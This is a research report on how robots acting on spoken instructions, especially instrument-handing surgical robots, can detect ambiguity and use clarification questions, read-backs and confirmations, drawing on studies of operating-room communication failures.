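# Confirmation and clarification protocols for robots acting on spoken instructions

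## How a spoken instruction becomes a robot's action

A spoken instruction is a request that a person says aloud and expects a robot to turn into physical action. Speech suits people whose hands are busy or have to stay clean. Zhou (2026) points out in *A Voice-Interactive Multi-Agent System for Smart Operating Rooms* that a surgeon in sterile gloves cannot touch a control panel and, without voice control, has to relay commands through a nurse. Speech also carries risks that a button does not, because the robot may mishear a word, pick the wrong object, or guess at a missing detail, and then move. Confirmation and clarification protocols are agreed ways for the robot and the person to catch such errors before or during the movement, using questions, repeats, briefings and reports of completion.

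In a human surgical team, the scrub nurse keeps the instruments sterile and in order, anticipates the next step of the operation, and hands the surgeon each instrument at the right moment and the right way round. Even brief interruptions could make the operation less efficient, according to *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, so a robot doing this job should stop to ask a question only when the answer is worth the delay. *RoboNurse-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such robot, which has an arm, a depth camera and a microphone and works at a table with six instruments that look alike. The operator says "give me" and the name of an instrument, and the arm fetches it.

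Suppose a surgeon says "give me the clamp" to such a robot while four clamps lie on its tray: short straight, long straight, short curved and long curved. All four match the instruction, but perhaps only one suits the vessel the surgeon is about to close.

### From sound to movement

The robot goes through five steps to bring the surgeon the requested clamp. Some systems run each step as a separate program, while others combine several steps in one neural network.

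The robot first turns speech into text. Zhou's system, which controls surgical lights, endoscopes and other devices, waits for a wake word, transcribes what follows, and corrects misheard instrument names by comparing their sounds with those of known medical terms. A language model (a neural network that reads and writes text) then separates commands from other talk. The typical error at this stage is a wrong word. Li and colleagues measured 99.5% accuracy on commands about instruments. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports about 98% accuracy for three people speaking 30 commands to a robot arm, with mistakes only in the longer, multi-step commands.

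Ordinary talk during an operation is much harder to transcribe than short, clear commands. Fumi, Bombieri and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectOR*, recorded a simulated aneurysm repair in Italian and tested three speech recognisers on five minutes of it. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken, ranged from 10.7% to 41.2%. Five minutes from one team is a small sample, but the results suggest that error rates for short, clear commands will not hold once people talk over each other. An average error rate also doesn't show which words were wrong. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, point out that a single mistaken name or number can change the whole operation even when the rest of the transcript is right.

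Next, the robot has to turn the text into a task, and it can get the task wrong even when the transcript is correct. *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity* (Williams, Yazdani and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who asks a robot, "Can you go back to the kitchen and grab the medical kit?" This is literally a question about the robot's abilities, but the speaker almost certainly means it as a request. Similarly, a surgeon who says "clamp" may be telling an assistant to close a vessel, and a robot that interprets the word as a request for the instrument will reach for the tray.

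The third step is grounding, or linking the words of an instruction to particular objects, places and movements. In RoboNurse-VLA, one vision program finds the named instrument and the surgeon's hand in the camera image, and another traces their outlines. An error at this step means choosing the wrong object. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) calls the clamp problem "instance ambiguity", meaning that the speaker uses a general class name when the scene contains several objects of that class. Adding words does not always help, since "the long clamp" still fits two of the four clamps, and "the clamp on the left" depends on whose left the surgeon means.

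Once the robot has identified its target, it plans where to grip the clamp, which way round to present it and when to let go. The instruction doesn't specify these details, so the robot has to guess them and may guess badly, for example by opening its gripper before the surgeon's hand has closed. Planning also takes up time in which someone could correct the robot. In Zhou's system, a language model writes a list of tasks, and the software starts on them as soon as the list is complete, while the model is still producing the rest of its answer. This cuts the total delay by about 30%, but leaves less time for someone to tell the robot that it has chosen the wrong object.

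The last step is movement, and a robot that has understood the instruction correctly can still grip badly. Before Li and colleagues trained their model on handovers, it lifted the correct instrument in 65% of trials and completed a handover from among six instruments in only 30%. After training on 648 demonstrations, it succeeded in every trial with the hand and the instruments resting on the table. Each of those requests named one of six distinct instruments, so the trials did not test ambiguous requests, such as one for "the clamp" when the tray holds four.

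### Why an early error looks like competence

Each step usually passes one answer to the next and drops the alternatives. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with smart-home commands spoken over a babble of voices. A speech recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model behind it produced an obviously absurd command to deactivate the feet. In another case, the recogniser turned "Turn off the screen brightness" into "turn off this room privately", and the language model produced a well-formed command to switch off privacy mode, which a device would have no reason to reject.

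When the babble was as loud as the speaker, the larger of the two recogniser-and-language-model pairs got 45% of these device commands right, compared with 90% in clean recordings. A comparable model that works directly from the audio, without a transcript, got 55% right in the same noise. This type of model still makes errors, though. The smaller version correctly recognised a request for music but changed "rap" to "rock".

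If an early step misinterprets an instruction, the later steps can still work perfectly. If the robot chooses the long straight clamp just because its detector scored it highest, the arm will still find it accurately, grip it firmly and offer it handle first. The surgeon sees a skilled movement and cannot tell whether the robot was guessing. Xu and colleagues note that some older dialogue systems avoided part of this problem by passing several possible transcripts to later steps, which could then weigh them.

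Such an error starts to have consequences at what Xu and colleagues call the commitment boundary, the moment when an interpretation that the system could still revise becomes stored information, a plan, or a request ready for execution. Before this point, a person can correct the robot with a word. Afterwards, the robot has to cancel or undo something, and stopping its speech does not stop its arm from moving.

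### Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty

An instruction can be unclear in different ways, which need different remedies. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) distinguish three such ways in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*.

- **Ambiguity:** the instruction has several admissible readings that lead to different robot actions. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when the table holds several apples.
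- **Vagueness:** the words set no exact value or limit. "Clean this table thoroughly" does not settle how clean is clean enough.
- **Uncertainty:** the robot lacks knowledge that it needs. Told to fetch a toy car from under the table, it cannot see whether the car is there.

The robot should look under the table for the toy car before it asks any question. With the four clamps, it should ask the surgeon to choose between them, which the surgeon can do in a word. For "Move it slightly," it needs to ask for a distance or make a small movement that the person can stop. Williams and colleagues make a related distinction between ambiguity and ignorance. A robot that knows of two medical kits has to find out which one the speaker means. If it knows of none, it has to find out what the speaker is talking about.

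Robotics papers use these words inconsistently. Sun and colleagues quote one author who equates uncertainty with ambiguity, and they list seven studies that treat missing information as ambiguity. They found only one earlier study, from 2006, that distinguished all three for service robots. One of the seven, *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025), labels "Adjust the position slightly and proceed" as ambiguous, though it would be vague under Sun and colleagues' definitions. The label matters because, if a detector flags "slightly" and "the clamp" in the same way, the robot cannot determine from the flag whether to ask how far to move or which clamp is meant.

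Sun and colleagues base their argument on dictionaries and examples and ran no experiment. Their categories also overlap in some cases. For example, they list an instruction that the robot mishears because of temporary noise under both ambiguity and uncertainty. Still, the distinction between an instruction with several possible meanings and one that gives no exact value is clear enough for designers to use.

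### How people establish that they have understood each other

People often give incomplete instructions, which usually work because the listener helps. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of how this happens. Speaker and listener rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know that they share. The speaker presents an utterance, which adds to common ground only once the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, but in robotics that term means linking words to objects, so this report uses "establishing common ground" instead.

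"Contributing to Discourse" (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) distinguishes four states a listener may be in: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing speech without catching the words, hearing the words correctly, and understanding what the speaker meant. A robot with a flawless transcript of "give me the clamp" has reached only the third state.

A listener can show understanding by nodding or saying "yeah", by continuing to pay attention, or by responding appropriately, such as by answering a question. A silent robot's response is the movement itself, so the surgeon learns how it interpreted the instruction only once the arm starts moving. People ask for more evidence when more depends on being understood. They aim for mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is presumably stricter for an instruction about a clamp during surgery than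 for small talk.

Clark and Brennan also explain why the surgeon does not say "the long curved clamp" every time. Speakers and listeners try to minimize their joint effort, and under time pressure it often takes less effort for the speaker to say something short and let the listener ask than to compose a perfect request. This works only if the listener can ask. Their evidence comes from conversations between people, and a robot shares far less background with a surgeon than a scrub nurse does, so it will probably need to ask more often.

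Designers can have a robot check an instruction with the speaker in several ways. The robot can ask a clarification question to get information missing from the instruction ("Straight or curved?"). In a confirmation, it states what it has understood ("The long curved clamp?"), and the person accepts or corrects it. A robot can misjudge whether to ask in two ways. It can ask an unneeded question, which is one about an instruction that was already clear, or it can carry out an ambiguous instruction without asking, which is called a missed ambiguity.

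In a read-back, the receiver of a message repeats it to the sender, who then checks the repetition in a step called the hear-back. Clark and Brennan record an everyday case in which one person gives part of a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first says yes. If a surgeon asks for the curved clamp, the robot repeats "straight clamp", and nobody corrects it, the surgeon has made a hear-back error.

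*Improving teamwork and communication in the operating room* (van Dalen, Swinkels and colleagues, 2022) describes closed-loop communication as three steps in a fixed order. The sender addresses the message to a named recipient, the recipient repeats its critical part, and the sender verifies that the recipient has it right. This guards well against mishearing, but it can leave an ambiguous instruction unresolved. If there are four clamps and the robot repeats "the clamp", the surgeon may say yes. Both have then followed the procedure, but the robot could still pick up the wrong clamp. To expose a wrong choice, the robot has to name the particular clamp it is about to pick up.

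### Systems that listen and act

Robots that take spoken instructions today mostly use one of two designs. In the first, a language model plans and other software moves the robot. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* describes a surgical robot from Johns Hopkins University that takes voice commands from the team. A language model plans the tasks and generates instructions, and a lower-level model guides the movements. Because the planner outputs text, it can produce a question as easily as a plan.

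The second design is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. One example is RoboNurse-VLA, for which Li and colleagues describe no way for the robot to answer the surgeon. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask-to-Clarify* that most such models likewise execute the instruction as if it were unambiguous, an approach they call "Listen-and-Act". Asked for "the mug" when several stand on the table, a typical model would pick one arbitrarily or fail.

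Training explains much of this. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) observes that the instructions in the training data are mostly short and explicit, naming an action, an object and a destination. Each comes with a demonstration of the task, so the data contain no case in which the robot should stay still, as Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They gave six trained models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen, from 200 starting positions. A real robot could receive the same input if its speech recogniser dropped a sentence. All six models started moving every time, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs.

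When the instruction is missing, a model can apparently infer the task from what it sees. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that one widely used model, given no instruction, succeeded in 31.6% of runs on tasks where the goal was clear from the view, against 5.8% where it was not. Models respond similarly to false instructions. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight models tasks that rested on a false premise, such as an object that was not there. The models completed the original task less often than usual, but even when they failed, the arm often kept approaching its original target along much the same early path. A person watching would see an ordinary failed attempt and could easily mistake the failure for a refusal.

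A few vision-language-action models can signal doubt. Lin and colleagues built one that keeps its arm still and asks before acting. *ProGAL-VLA* (Darabi and Trivedi, 2026) detects ambiguity from how widely the model spreads its attention over the objects in view. Using this signal raised the clarification rate on ambiguous inputs from 9% to 81% without reducing success on clear ones.

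## What surgical teams show about how instructions fail

A robot that asks about unclear instructions can prevent errors caused by their wording. But researchers who observed surgical teams found that many spoken exchanges in operating rooms fail even though everyone understands what was said. A robot that hands over instruments will take part in the same kind of exchange, so it will need safeguards against these failures too.

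### Four types of failure

Lingard, Espin and colleagues (2004), in *Communication failures in the operating room*, drew up a classification of such failures that later studies have reused. Three trained observers spent 90 hours observing 94 surgeons, anesthesiologists, nurses and trainees in 48 general and vascular operations. They mostly watched the first two hours of an operation, when most of the talk about the procedure takes place, and left out social conversation. They recorded 421 communication events, defined as verbal or nonverbal exchanges about the operation between two or more people. The researchers classed 129 of these (30.6%) as failures.

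Lingard and colleagues counted an exchange as a failure if something was wrong with its timing (occasion), its information (content), its result (purpose) or the group taking part (audience). The four terms in parentheses come from the study of rhetoric.

Occasion failures were the most common, at 45.7% of all failures. In one, a surgeon asked more than an hour into the operation whether the patient had received antibiotics. The question was clear and went to the right person, but it came too late to be of much use, because antibiotics should be given within 30 minutes of the incision.

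Content failures (35.7%) involved missing or, less often, inaccurate information. A misheard drug dose would count as a content failure. In the researchers' example, an anesthesia trainee asked whether the patient had a bed in intensive care. The surgeon replied that the patient probably didn't need one, that there probably wasn't one free, and that they would go ahead. The trainee still did not know whether anyone had requested a bed, or what the team would do if the patient needed one.

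In a purpose failure (24.0%), the exchange usually ended without resolving the issue that prompted it. During an operation on a living liver donor, two nurses discussed whether the basin they were preparing for the liver needed ice. Neither knew, and they did not discuss it further.

In every audience failure (20.9%), someone who should have taken part was absent. For example, nurses and an anesthesiologist decided how to position a patient without a surgeon present. Surgeons have their own requirements for positioning, and the team sometimes had to move the patient again once the surgeon arrived.

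These shares add up to about 126% because one exchange can fail in several ways. The researchers assigned 163 labels to the 129 failures. For example, they counted the conversation about the intensive care bed under both content and purpose because it lacked information and left the question open.

In one of the recorded failures, a surgeon asked for a "wishbone", but the one available was not the one the surgeon wanted. The scrub nurse explained how hard it was to change the standing equipment order, which the two of them had discussed before. A robot in the nurse's place could have asked "Which wishbone?" and received a clear answer, but the right instrument would still not have been in the room. The team already knew about the problem and could have raised it before the operation. Lingard and colleagues proposed a checklist for such conversations and later tested it in a 2008 study of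 team briefings.

The failure rate for surgical talk can differ widely from the original study's 30.6%. *A mixed methods observational simulation-based study of interprofessional team communication* applied the same four failure types to 29 simulated scenarios and found 58 failures among 1,091 events, or about 5%. Simulations differ from real operations, and the rate also depends on how finely observers divide a conversation into events. In the original study, the analysts settled disagreements by discussion, so the count reflects their shared judgement. The failure types are therefore more useful to a designer than the percentages.

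### What the failures led to

Lingard and colleagues saw 36.4% of the failures affect the team's work. The most common effects were inefficiency (23 failures), tension in the team (16) and delay (10). Only one failure contributed to what the researchers called a procedural error. An anesthesia trainee inserted one type of intravenous line before the surgeon arrived and said that a transplant required another. Replacing the line took more than 30 minutes, and each step added to the patient's risk. The exchange came too late and did not include the senior anesthesiologist who had chosen the first line.

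The 36.4% is therefore not a rate of injury. Lingard and colleagues write that these effects "jeopardized patient safety", but they infer this from theories of error in which extra mental load, broken routines and tension make mistakes more likely. Other papers have repeated the claim. *Predictive Role of Moral Injury and Burnout in Professional Communication*, for example, associates at least one-third of failures with risks to patient safety. The 36.4% isn't an upper limit on harm either, because the observers could not see effects that appeared later or elsewhere, such as an infection after the operation or a shortage of equipment in another room.

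The researchers saw a visible effect after 55.9% of occasion failures and 45.5% of purpose failures, but after only 25.0% of audience failures and 22.2% of content failures. Colleagues may often have filled in missing information from what they knew about the operation. A robot that knows less would do this less reliably, so incomplete instructions could well cause it more trouble than they cause a nurse.

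Lingard and colleagues warn that when failures have no visible effect, a team can develop a false sense of safety and drift into riskier habits until something goes wrong. A robot that guesses could encourage the same drift. Suppose the surgeon nearly always wants the long curved clamp, and the robot always picks that one when it hears "the clamp". The team would learn that "the clamp" is enough, and would not discover that the robot had been guessing until the surgeon needed a different one.

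### Cases that ended in injury

In *Patterns of Communication Breakdowns Resulting in Injury to Surgical Patients*, Greenberg, Regenbogen and colleagues (2007) worked backwards from injuries to communication failures, using a review of 444 malpractice claims from four insurers. They found 60 cases in which a communication breakdown had harmed a patient. Of the 81 breakdowns in these cases, 92% were verbal and 64% involved one sender and one receiver, as in a request for a clamp. Only 30% occurred during the operation, and the rest came before or after it.

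These cases establish that failed exchanges can contribute to serious injury, which 90 hours of observation could not show. In one of the most common breakdowns, a trainee surgeon did not tell the senior surgeon about a critical event. Asking for clarification could not fix this type of failure, because the senior surgeon had received no message to ask about.

Selecting cases by their outcome limits what they can show about causes. Greenberg and colleagues report that the people involved differed in status in 74% of the material and that responsibilities were unclear in 73%. But surgeons speak to people of lower rank all day, and a difference in status may be just as common in exchanges that go well. To find out whether it raises the risk, researchers would need to compare these cases with exchanges that ended without injury, which malpractice claims don't include. Without those exchanges,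 they also can't tell how often a breakdown leads to harm. Injured patients who never made a claim are missing too, and reviewers who know that a case ended badly may be quicker to see a breakdown in it.

A larger set of claims has the same problem. The malpractice insurer CRICO reported communication failures in 37% of 8,445 cases involving a high-severity injury. It also counted late, inaccurate or illegible entries in medical records as communication failures, so the figure covers much more than speech.

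Greenberg and colleagues recommend making read-backs standard, along with structured handoffs and fixed rules for when staff must contact the senior surgeon. They estimate that their proposed interventions could have prevented 45% to 73% of the breakdowns. This estimate is a judgement about past cases, and its wide range shows how uncertain it is.

### Complex operations on video

Observers who take notes in real time inevitably miss things. Hu, Arriaga and colleagues (2012), in *Deconstructing intraoperative communication failures*, instead video-recorded and transcribed six complex operations totaling 22 hours. They found between 13 and 48 failures in each operation, with an average of 29, or one every 8 minutes. Lingard's observers recorded one about every 42 minutes. The two rates do not show that one group of teams communicated worse than the other, because the operations Hu's team studied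 were more complex and researchers can replay a video.

The mix of failures also differed. Audience and purpose failures each accounted for more than 40%, while occasion failures had been the most common in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues added a category for failures in the hospital's communication systems, which made up 26% of the total. About a quarter of these system failures concerned the equipment needed for the operation. A robot that understands every word during an operation may still be unable to help if nobody has told its operators which clamps the surgeon will need.

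Inefficiency, in the form of extra discussion or work, followed 81% of the failures on video. Safety problems seem to have been much rarer. *Protecting patients from an unsafe system* (Hu, Arriaga and Roth, 2012), a related analysis of ten filmed operations, found an average of three delays or safety concerns per operation, most often because of problems with communication or the design of the room. Interrupting the surgeon every 8 minutes to prevent a few wasted words would therefore not be worthwhile unless the safeguard also caught the rare failures that matter.

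Working together for longer may not prevent these failures. In *Familiarity and Communication in the Operating Room*, Frasier, Pavuluri Quamme and colleagues (2019) asked six members of each of ten surgical teams how many earlier operations they had shared with each of the others. They compared the answers with 2,570 communication events in 48 hours of recordings from the teams' open operations. Pairs who had shared more operations did not communicate more, and the researchers found no significant link between familiarity and ineffective communication. Pairs from different professions were more likely to have at least one ineffective exchange. Hu and colleagues had also found that exchanges between professions failed nearly twice as often as those within one.

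Ten operations are too few to rule out a benefit from familiarity, but a hospital should not assume that a few months of working together will be enough to resolve misunderstandings between a surgeon and a robot. The surgeon and the scrub nurse already belong to different professions, and a robot replacing the nurse would take over an exchange that is prone to failure between people.

### When the surgeon sits apart from the team

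In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and steers the instruments by hand, while the rest of the team stays at the operating table. The surgeon gives spoken instructions to the team, not the robot, and the team changes instruments, applies suction or holds tissue aside. Research on these teams shows what happens to spoken instructions when speaker and listener can no longer rely on seeing each other.

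Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot‑assisted surgery*, identify the surgeon's separation from the team as the main contributor to workflow interruptions. Schreyer, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *RAS-NOTECHS*, reviewed the literature and listed the problems this separation creates. The team may not know whom the surgeon is addressing, and finds directional cues harder to interpret. The surgeon, whose face is in the console, cannot see whether anyone has received a request and needs someone to confirm it aloud.

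Schreyer and colleagues also observed five operations, which they divided into 52 periods. In only one period, a team member who was unsure whom the surgeon had addressed asked about it. The researchers point out that people need to ask only when they are in doubt, so the low figure does not prove that staff kept quiet when they should have asked.

A request for a clamp depends on the listener identifying the right object. In *Put the what, where?*, Satchidanand, Higginbotham and colleagues (2021) transcribed all communication within surgical teams during ten robot-assisted operations to remove a prostate or bladder. They examined 46 moments when someone pointed out an object or area, such as a place to cut. In 22% of these moments, the listener identified the wrong target or none at all.

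The most common method, used in 45% of cases, combined speech with a gesture or with something visible, such as a movement of the camera. It led to the fewest misunderstandings. In 26% of cases, speakers relied only on context-dependent words such as "here" or "that", and 42% of these attempts failed. With 46 cases, that is roughly 5 failures in 12 attempts, so the exact percentage means little. But the pattern makes sense, since a listener can't tell where "here" is without seeing what the speaker is looking at.

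Brennan and Jarvis (2024), in *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, advise surgical teams to avoid words such as "it", "that" and "these" at critical moments and to ask for instruments by name. They also recommend stopping briefly to clarify if there is any doubt. Their article offers professional advice and does not test it.

Surgeons often leave details out of their requests and still get what they want. *Variability and interpretation of communication taxonomy during robot‐assisted surgery* (Raheem, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) reviewed recordings of 26 operations in which three surgeons made 1,000 requests to six assistants. When the surgeons wanted an instrument changed, 77% of their requests were non-specific. Across tasks, the assistants acted on incomplete requests in a median of 5 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for complete ones, and the two kinds did not differ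 significantly in the inconveniences that followed.

These timings fit Clark and Brennan's account of why speakers keep requests short, but they are weaker evidence that short requests are safe, because the surgeons chose when to use them. They may have shortened requests only when the next step was obvious, and their human assistants could follow the operation. A robot could also accept short requests if it could tell when the unspoken part was obvious, but that is a difficult problem.

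A surgeon working with the instrument-handing robot stands at the table and can see its arm, so physical separation is less of a problem than at a console. But a robot that receives only a transcript is in a worse position than an assistant who cannot see the surgeon's hands. If the surgeon points at a clamp on the tray and says "that one", the transcript does not show which instrument the surgeon means. Satchidanand's results suggest that the robot should combine speech with its camera's view of the surgeon's hand, and should treat "that one" as incomplete if it cannot see the gesture.

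Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2016), in *Coming Up!*, studied how nurses respond to surgeons' requests. They found that a spoken acknowledgement was important when a nurse could not fulfil a request at once or when the surgeon could not see the person addressed. A robot should likewise say that it has received a request when its arm is out of sight or has to finish another task first. If the surgeon can see the robot reaching for a clamp, the movement may be acknowledgement enough.

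The percentages do not transfer to robots, since they describe trained people talking to other trained people. The studies of robot-assisted surgery also do not combine into one overall estimate. In *Team interactions in robotic-assisted surgery*, Nyein, Canady and colleagues (2025) reviewed 54 studies and found that researchers used "communication" for anything from the clarity of sound through loudspeakers to general ratings of how well a team shared information. Many of the studies did support explicit communication through both speech and gesture. At least half concerned one robotic system, the da Vinci, and the reviewers warn that their findings may not apply to newer systems with different designs.

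### Matching safeguards to failures

The table applies Lingard's four types to the robot with four clamps on its tray. It splits content failures in two because missing and inaccurate information need different safeguards. The robot errors are inferences from what happens in human teams, and the safeguards are candidates that later sections examine.

| Failure type | Possible robot error | Safeguard that could catch it | Would a question about wording help? |
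|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion: the exchange comes too late | The robot reports that the long curved clamp is missing only when the surgeon asks for it | A check of the tray and the planned steps before the operation | No, because the words are clear |
| Content: information is missing | The robot hears "the clamp" and picks one of the four | A clarification question before the arm moves | Yes |
| Content: information is inaccurate | The robot hears "straight" when the surgeon said "curved" | A confirmation or read-back that names the clamp | Only if the robot notices that something is wrong |
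| Purpose: the matter stays unresolved | The robot asks which clamp, gets no answer, and drops the request | A rule that keeps the request open, and a report when the robot has completed it or cannot do so | No, because someone has to follow up |
| Audience: the wrong people take part | The robot acts on "clamp" when the surgeon was telling an assistant to close a vessel | Addressing the robot by name, with roles agreed beforehand | No, unless the robot also asks whether the surgeon meant it |

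A question about wording, such as "Straight or curved?", asks for a missing detail and so addresses only content failures. In Lingard's study, 83 of the 129 failures had no flaw in content. A robot that asked a perfect question about every incomplete instruction would have prevented none of those 83. It would also have failed to prevent some of the other 46, either because the information was wrong but sounded complete, or because the exchange had a second flaw.

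Missing information would probably cause a larger share of a robot's failures than of a nurse's. But asking clarification questions would not prevent failures that happen because the robot doesn't realize the surgeon is speaking to someone else, or because a clamp is missing from the tray.

A clarification question can fail in the same ways as any other exchange. If the robot asks "Straight or curved?" after its gripper has closed on the straight clamp, a surgeon who wants the curved one has to wait while the robot puts the clamp back. If the surgeon is talking to the anesthesiologist, the question may go unanswered, or the robot may mistake a word from that conversation for the answer. The robot therefore has to detect the missing detail before its arm moves and while the surgeon can still answer.

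## Detecting that an instruction is unclear

A robot can ask about a missing detail only if some signal shows that the detail is missing. The speech recogniser can give a confidence score for the words, the camera can show how many objects fit the description, and a language model may give different answers to the same question when it is repeated. Each signal misses some unclear instructions, and the designer has to decide how strong a signal must be before the robot asks.

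### Signals in the voice

Speech recognisers can attach a confidence score to their output, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) sets two thresholds on this score for groups of drones. The drones carry out a command that reaches the upper threshold, ask the operator to confirm one that falls between the two, and ask for clarification of one that falls below the lower threshold. Critical commands, such as aborting a mission, need confirmation however high they score.

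With a higher confidence threshold, a robot catches more misheard commands but also questions more correct ones. For each threshold, *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) counted how many of 480 recorded utterances were correctly flagged as containing errors and how many were flagged by mistake.

In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (2023), a recogniser got every command right ten times out of ten in quiet conditions. With noise like that of a busy restaurant, it still got most commands right every time, but "open tool" and "close tool" dropped to seven out of ten. For a robot that hands over instruments, those would be the commands to release and grip. Because noise affects some words more than others, a hospital would need to repeat this measurement in its own operating rooms.

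A high score only means that the words are probably right. It does not show which of the four clamps the surgeon wants.

A transcript also leaves out prosody, which is the stress, rhythm and intonation of speech. *Enhancing Speech Instruction Understanding and Disambiguation in Robotics via Speech Prosody* (Sasu, Yamoah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Place the coke can beside the pringles on the counter". The speaker may want the can put next to the pringles, which are on the counter, or may want the can that is already beside the pringles moved to the counter. Pauses and emphasis can distinguish the two meanings.

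The researchers recorded 22 people saying 35 ambiguous instructions, once for each of two meanings, which gave 1,540 recordings. Their software measures the prosody of each word and labels the word as part of the goal, as a descriptive detail, or as neither. A language model then receives the transcript and the labels and chooses between two plans. With only the transcript, it chose correctly 50% of the time. With the labels, the best combination of models reached 71.96%.

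That is a real improvement, but a robot that acted on it would still choose the wrong plan more than a quarter of the time. The speakers were all aged 18 to 22 and knew which meaning they had to convey, so they may have stressed it more than people do at work. The 220 test recordings also covered only five different sentences, with 44 recordings of each. Prosody helps mainly when a sentence has two possible structures. For example, a surgeon's pauses and emphasis in "give me the clamp" probably won't reveal that they want the long curved one.

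Tone of voice can also show that a person is not satisfied. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) describes a robot test called Check Yes, in which the robot lifts one of two identical bottles. The person then says the same words either way, and only the intonation shows whether the robot should keep that bottle or switch to the other.

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hear2Act*, found that models can detect such cues but make little use of them. They simulated customer service conversations in which a synthetic voice accepted a suggestion hesitantly because the customer had an unstated need. Adding the audio to the transcript raised the success rate of two models only from 14.3% to 15.1%. The rate rose to 39.6% when the models first judged from the audio whether the matter was settled and wrote down that judgement. Both models were small and the customers were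 simulated, but a designer could try the same approach by having one program detect hesitation and pass a written note to the planner.

### Counting the objects that fit

The clearest sign that "give me the clamp" is ambiguous is that there is more than one clamp on the tray. *Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) combines the number of matching objects with speech-recognition confidence. If a person says "Give me the apple" and the robot sees several apples, the software gives each apple the same probability. With four clamps on the tray, each would get a probability of about a quarter, even if the recogniser was almost certain of the word "clamp".

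*CIRRA* (2026) applies a similar check to actions and places. A language model examines each action in an instruction to a household robot. If the action matches none of the robot's skills or more than one, or if its location is incomplete, the robot asks a question and offers a short list of possible meanings.

People sometimes ask for an object without naming it. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) tested a mobile robot in a mock home where it had mapped 114 objects. A person pointed and made a request at one of three levels of detail, such as "Bring me that stuffed pig", "Bring me that doll" or just "Bring me that". The robot gave each object a probability based on the words, the pointing direction, and the area that the Japanese words for "this" and "that" usually refer to. A language model then received the five most likely objects and either picked one or asked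 a question.

Without asking questions, the robot identified the right object for 53% of the most detailed requests but only 13% of the "Bring me that" requests. One question raised these rates to 63% and 37%. People standing in the robot's place understood "Bring me that" 67% of the time without asking and 93% of the time with a question. Part of the problem was that, before any question, the robot's shortlist of five objects contained the right one for only 47% of the "Bring me that" requests, so a question offering those five would often have left it out.

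Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) report in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* that detecting ambiguity and resolving it through conversation raised the average success rate of real robots from 69.6% to 97.1%.

Counting the objects that match an instruction can mislead a robot in both directions. If gauze hides three of the four clamps, the camera shows only one, and the instruction appears clear. If the tray holds two identical clamps, the instruction appears unclear, but either clamp would do. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) excludes choices between interchangeable tableware from a set of ambiguous household instructions, because a sensible assistant would just take one. A robot should likewise ask only when the candidates differ in a way that matters for the task.

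### Repeated answers and self-ratings

Some unclear instructions, such as "Cook something delicious for me", contain nothing that software can count. It can instead give the instruction to a language model several times and measure how much the answers differ.

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collects 15 answers from a language model for each instruction. The examples in the prompt vary each time, and the list of objects is shuffled because its order can influence the answer. If the instruction is "pick a block" and the scene contains a red, a yellow and a blue block, the answers may be yellow, then red, then blue. The software converts the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers and uses the average distance between answers as an uncertainty score, which is zero if every answer is the same block. When the score is high, the model also checks whether the robot could do the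 task, and if so, the robot asks a question.

Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for clear commands, so about one clear command in five scores above it. They tested the score on a dataset of 5,222 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. With the best of three models, a randomly chosen unclear command scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one 87% of the time.

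The method missed "Cook something delicious for me", which scored 1.22, just below the threshold of 1.24. It also does not distinguish ambiguity from a lack of information about the surroundings. If the robot hasn't yet seen the object it needs, it asks the user for clarification instead of going to look for the object.

Repeated answers measure whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. A model with a strong preference for the long curved clamp could pick it 15 times out of 15, and the score would show no ambiguity. Derner notes that ten answers to the same question are often unanimous, which makes them a coarse signal.

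To get a finer estimate, Derner also has the model rate how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these ratings with the ten answers to produce a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. The next section covers how a designer can weigh this probability against the consequences of different errors.

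A model's own rating of its understanding would be risky to use alone. In *CLARA*, which is unrelated to the 2023 method of the same name, Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) observe that vision-language models tend to overrate their grasp of vague requests such as "clean the room". Six participants tried three scenes, including a messy desk, and rated how well a generated image of the finished scene matched what they had wanted. Google's Gemini 2.0, which did not ask questions, scored 1.40 out of 5, while a system that asked questions first scored 2.90.

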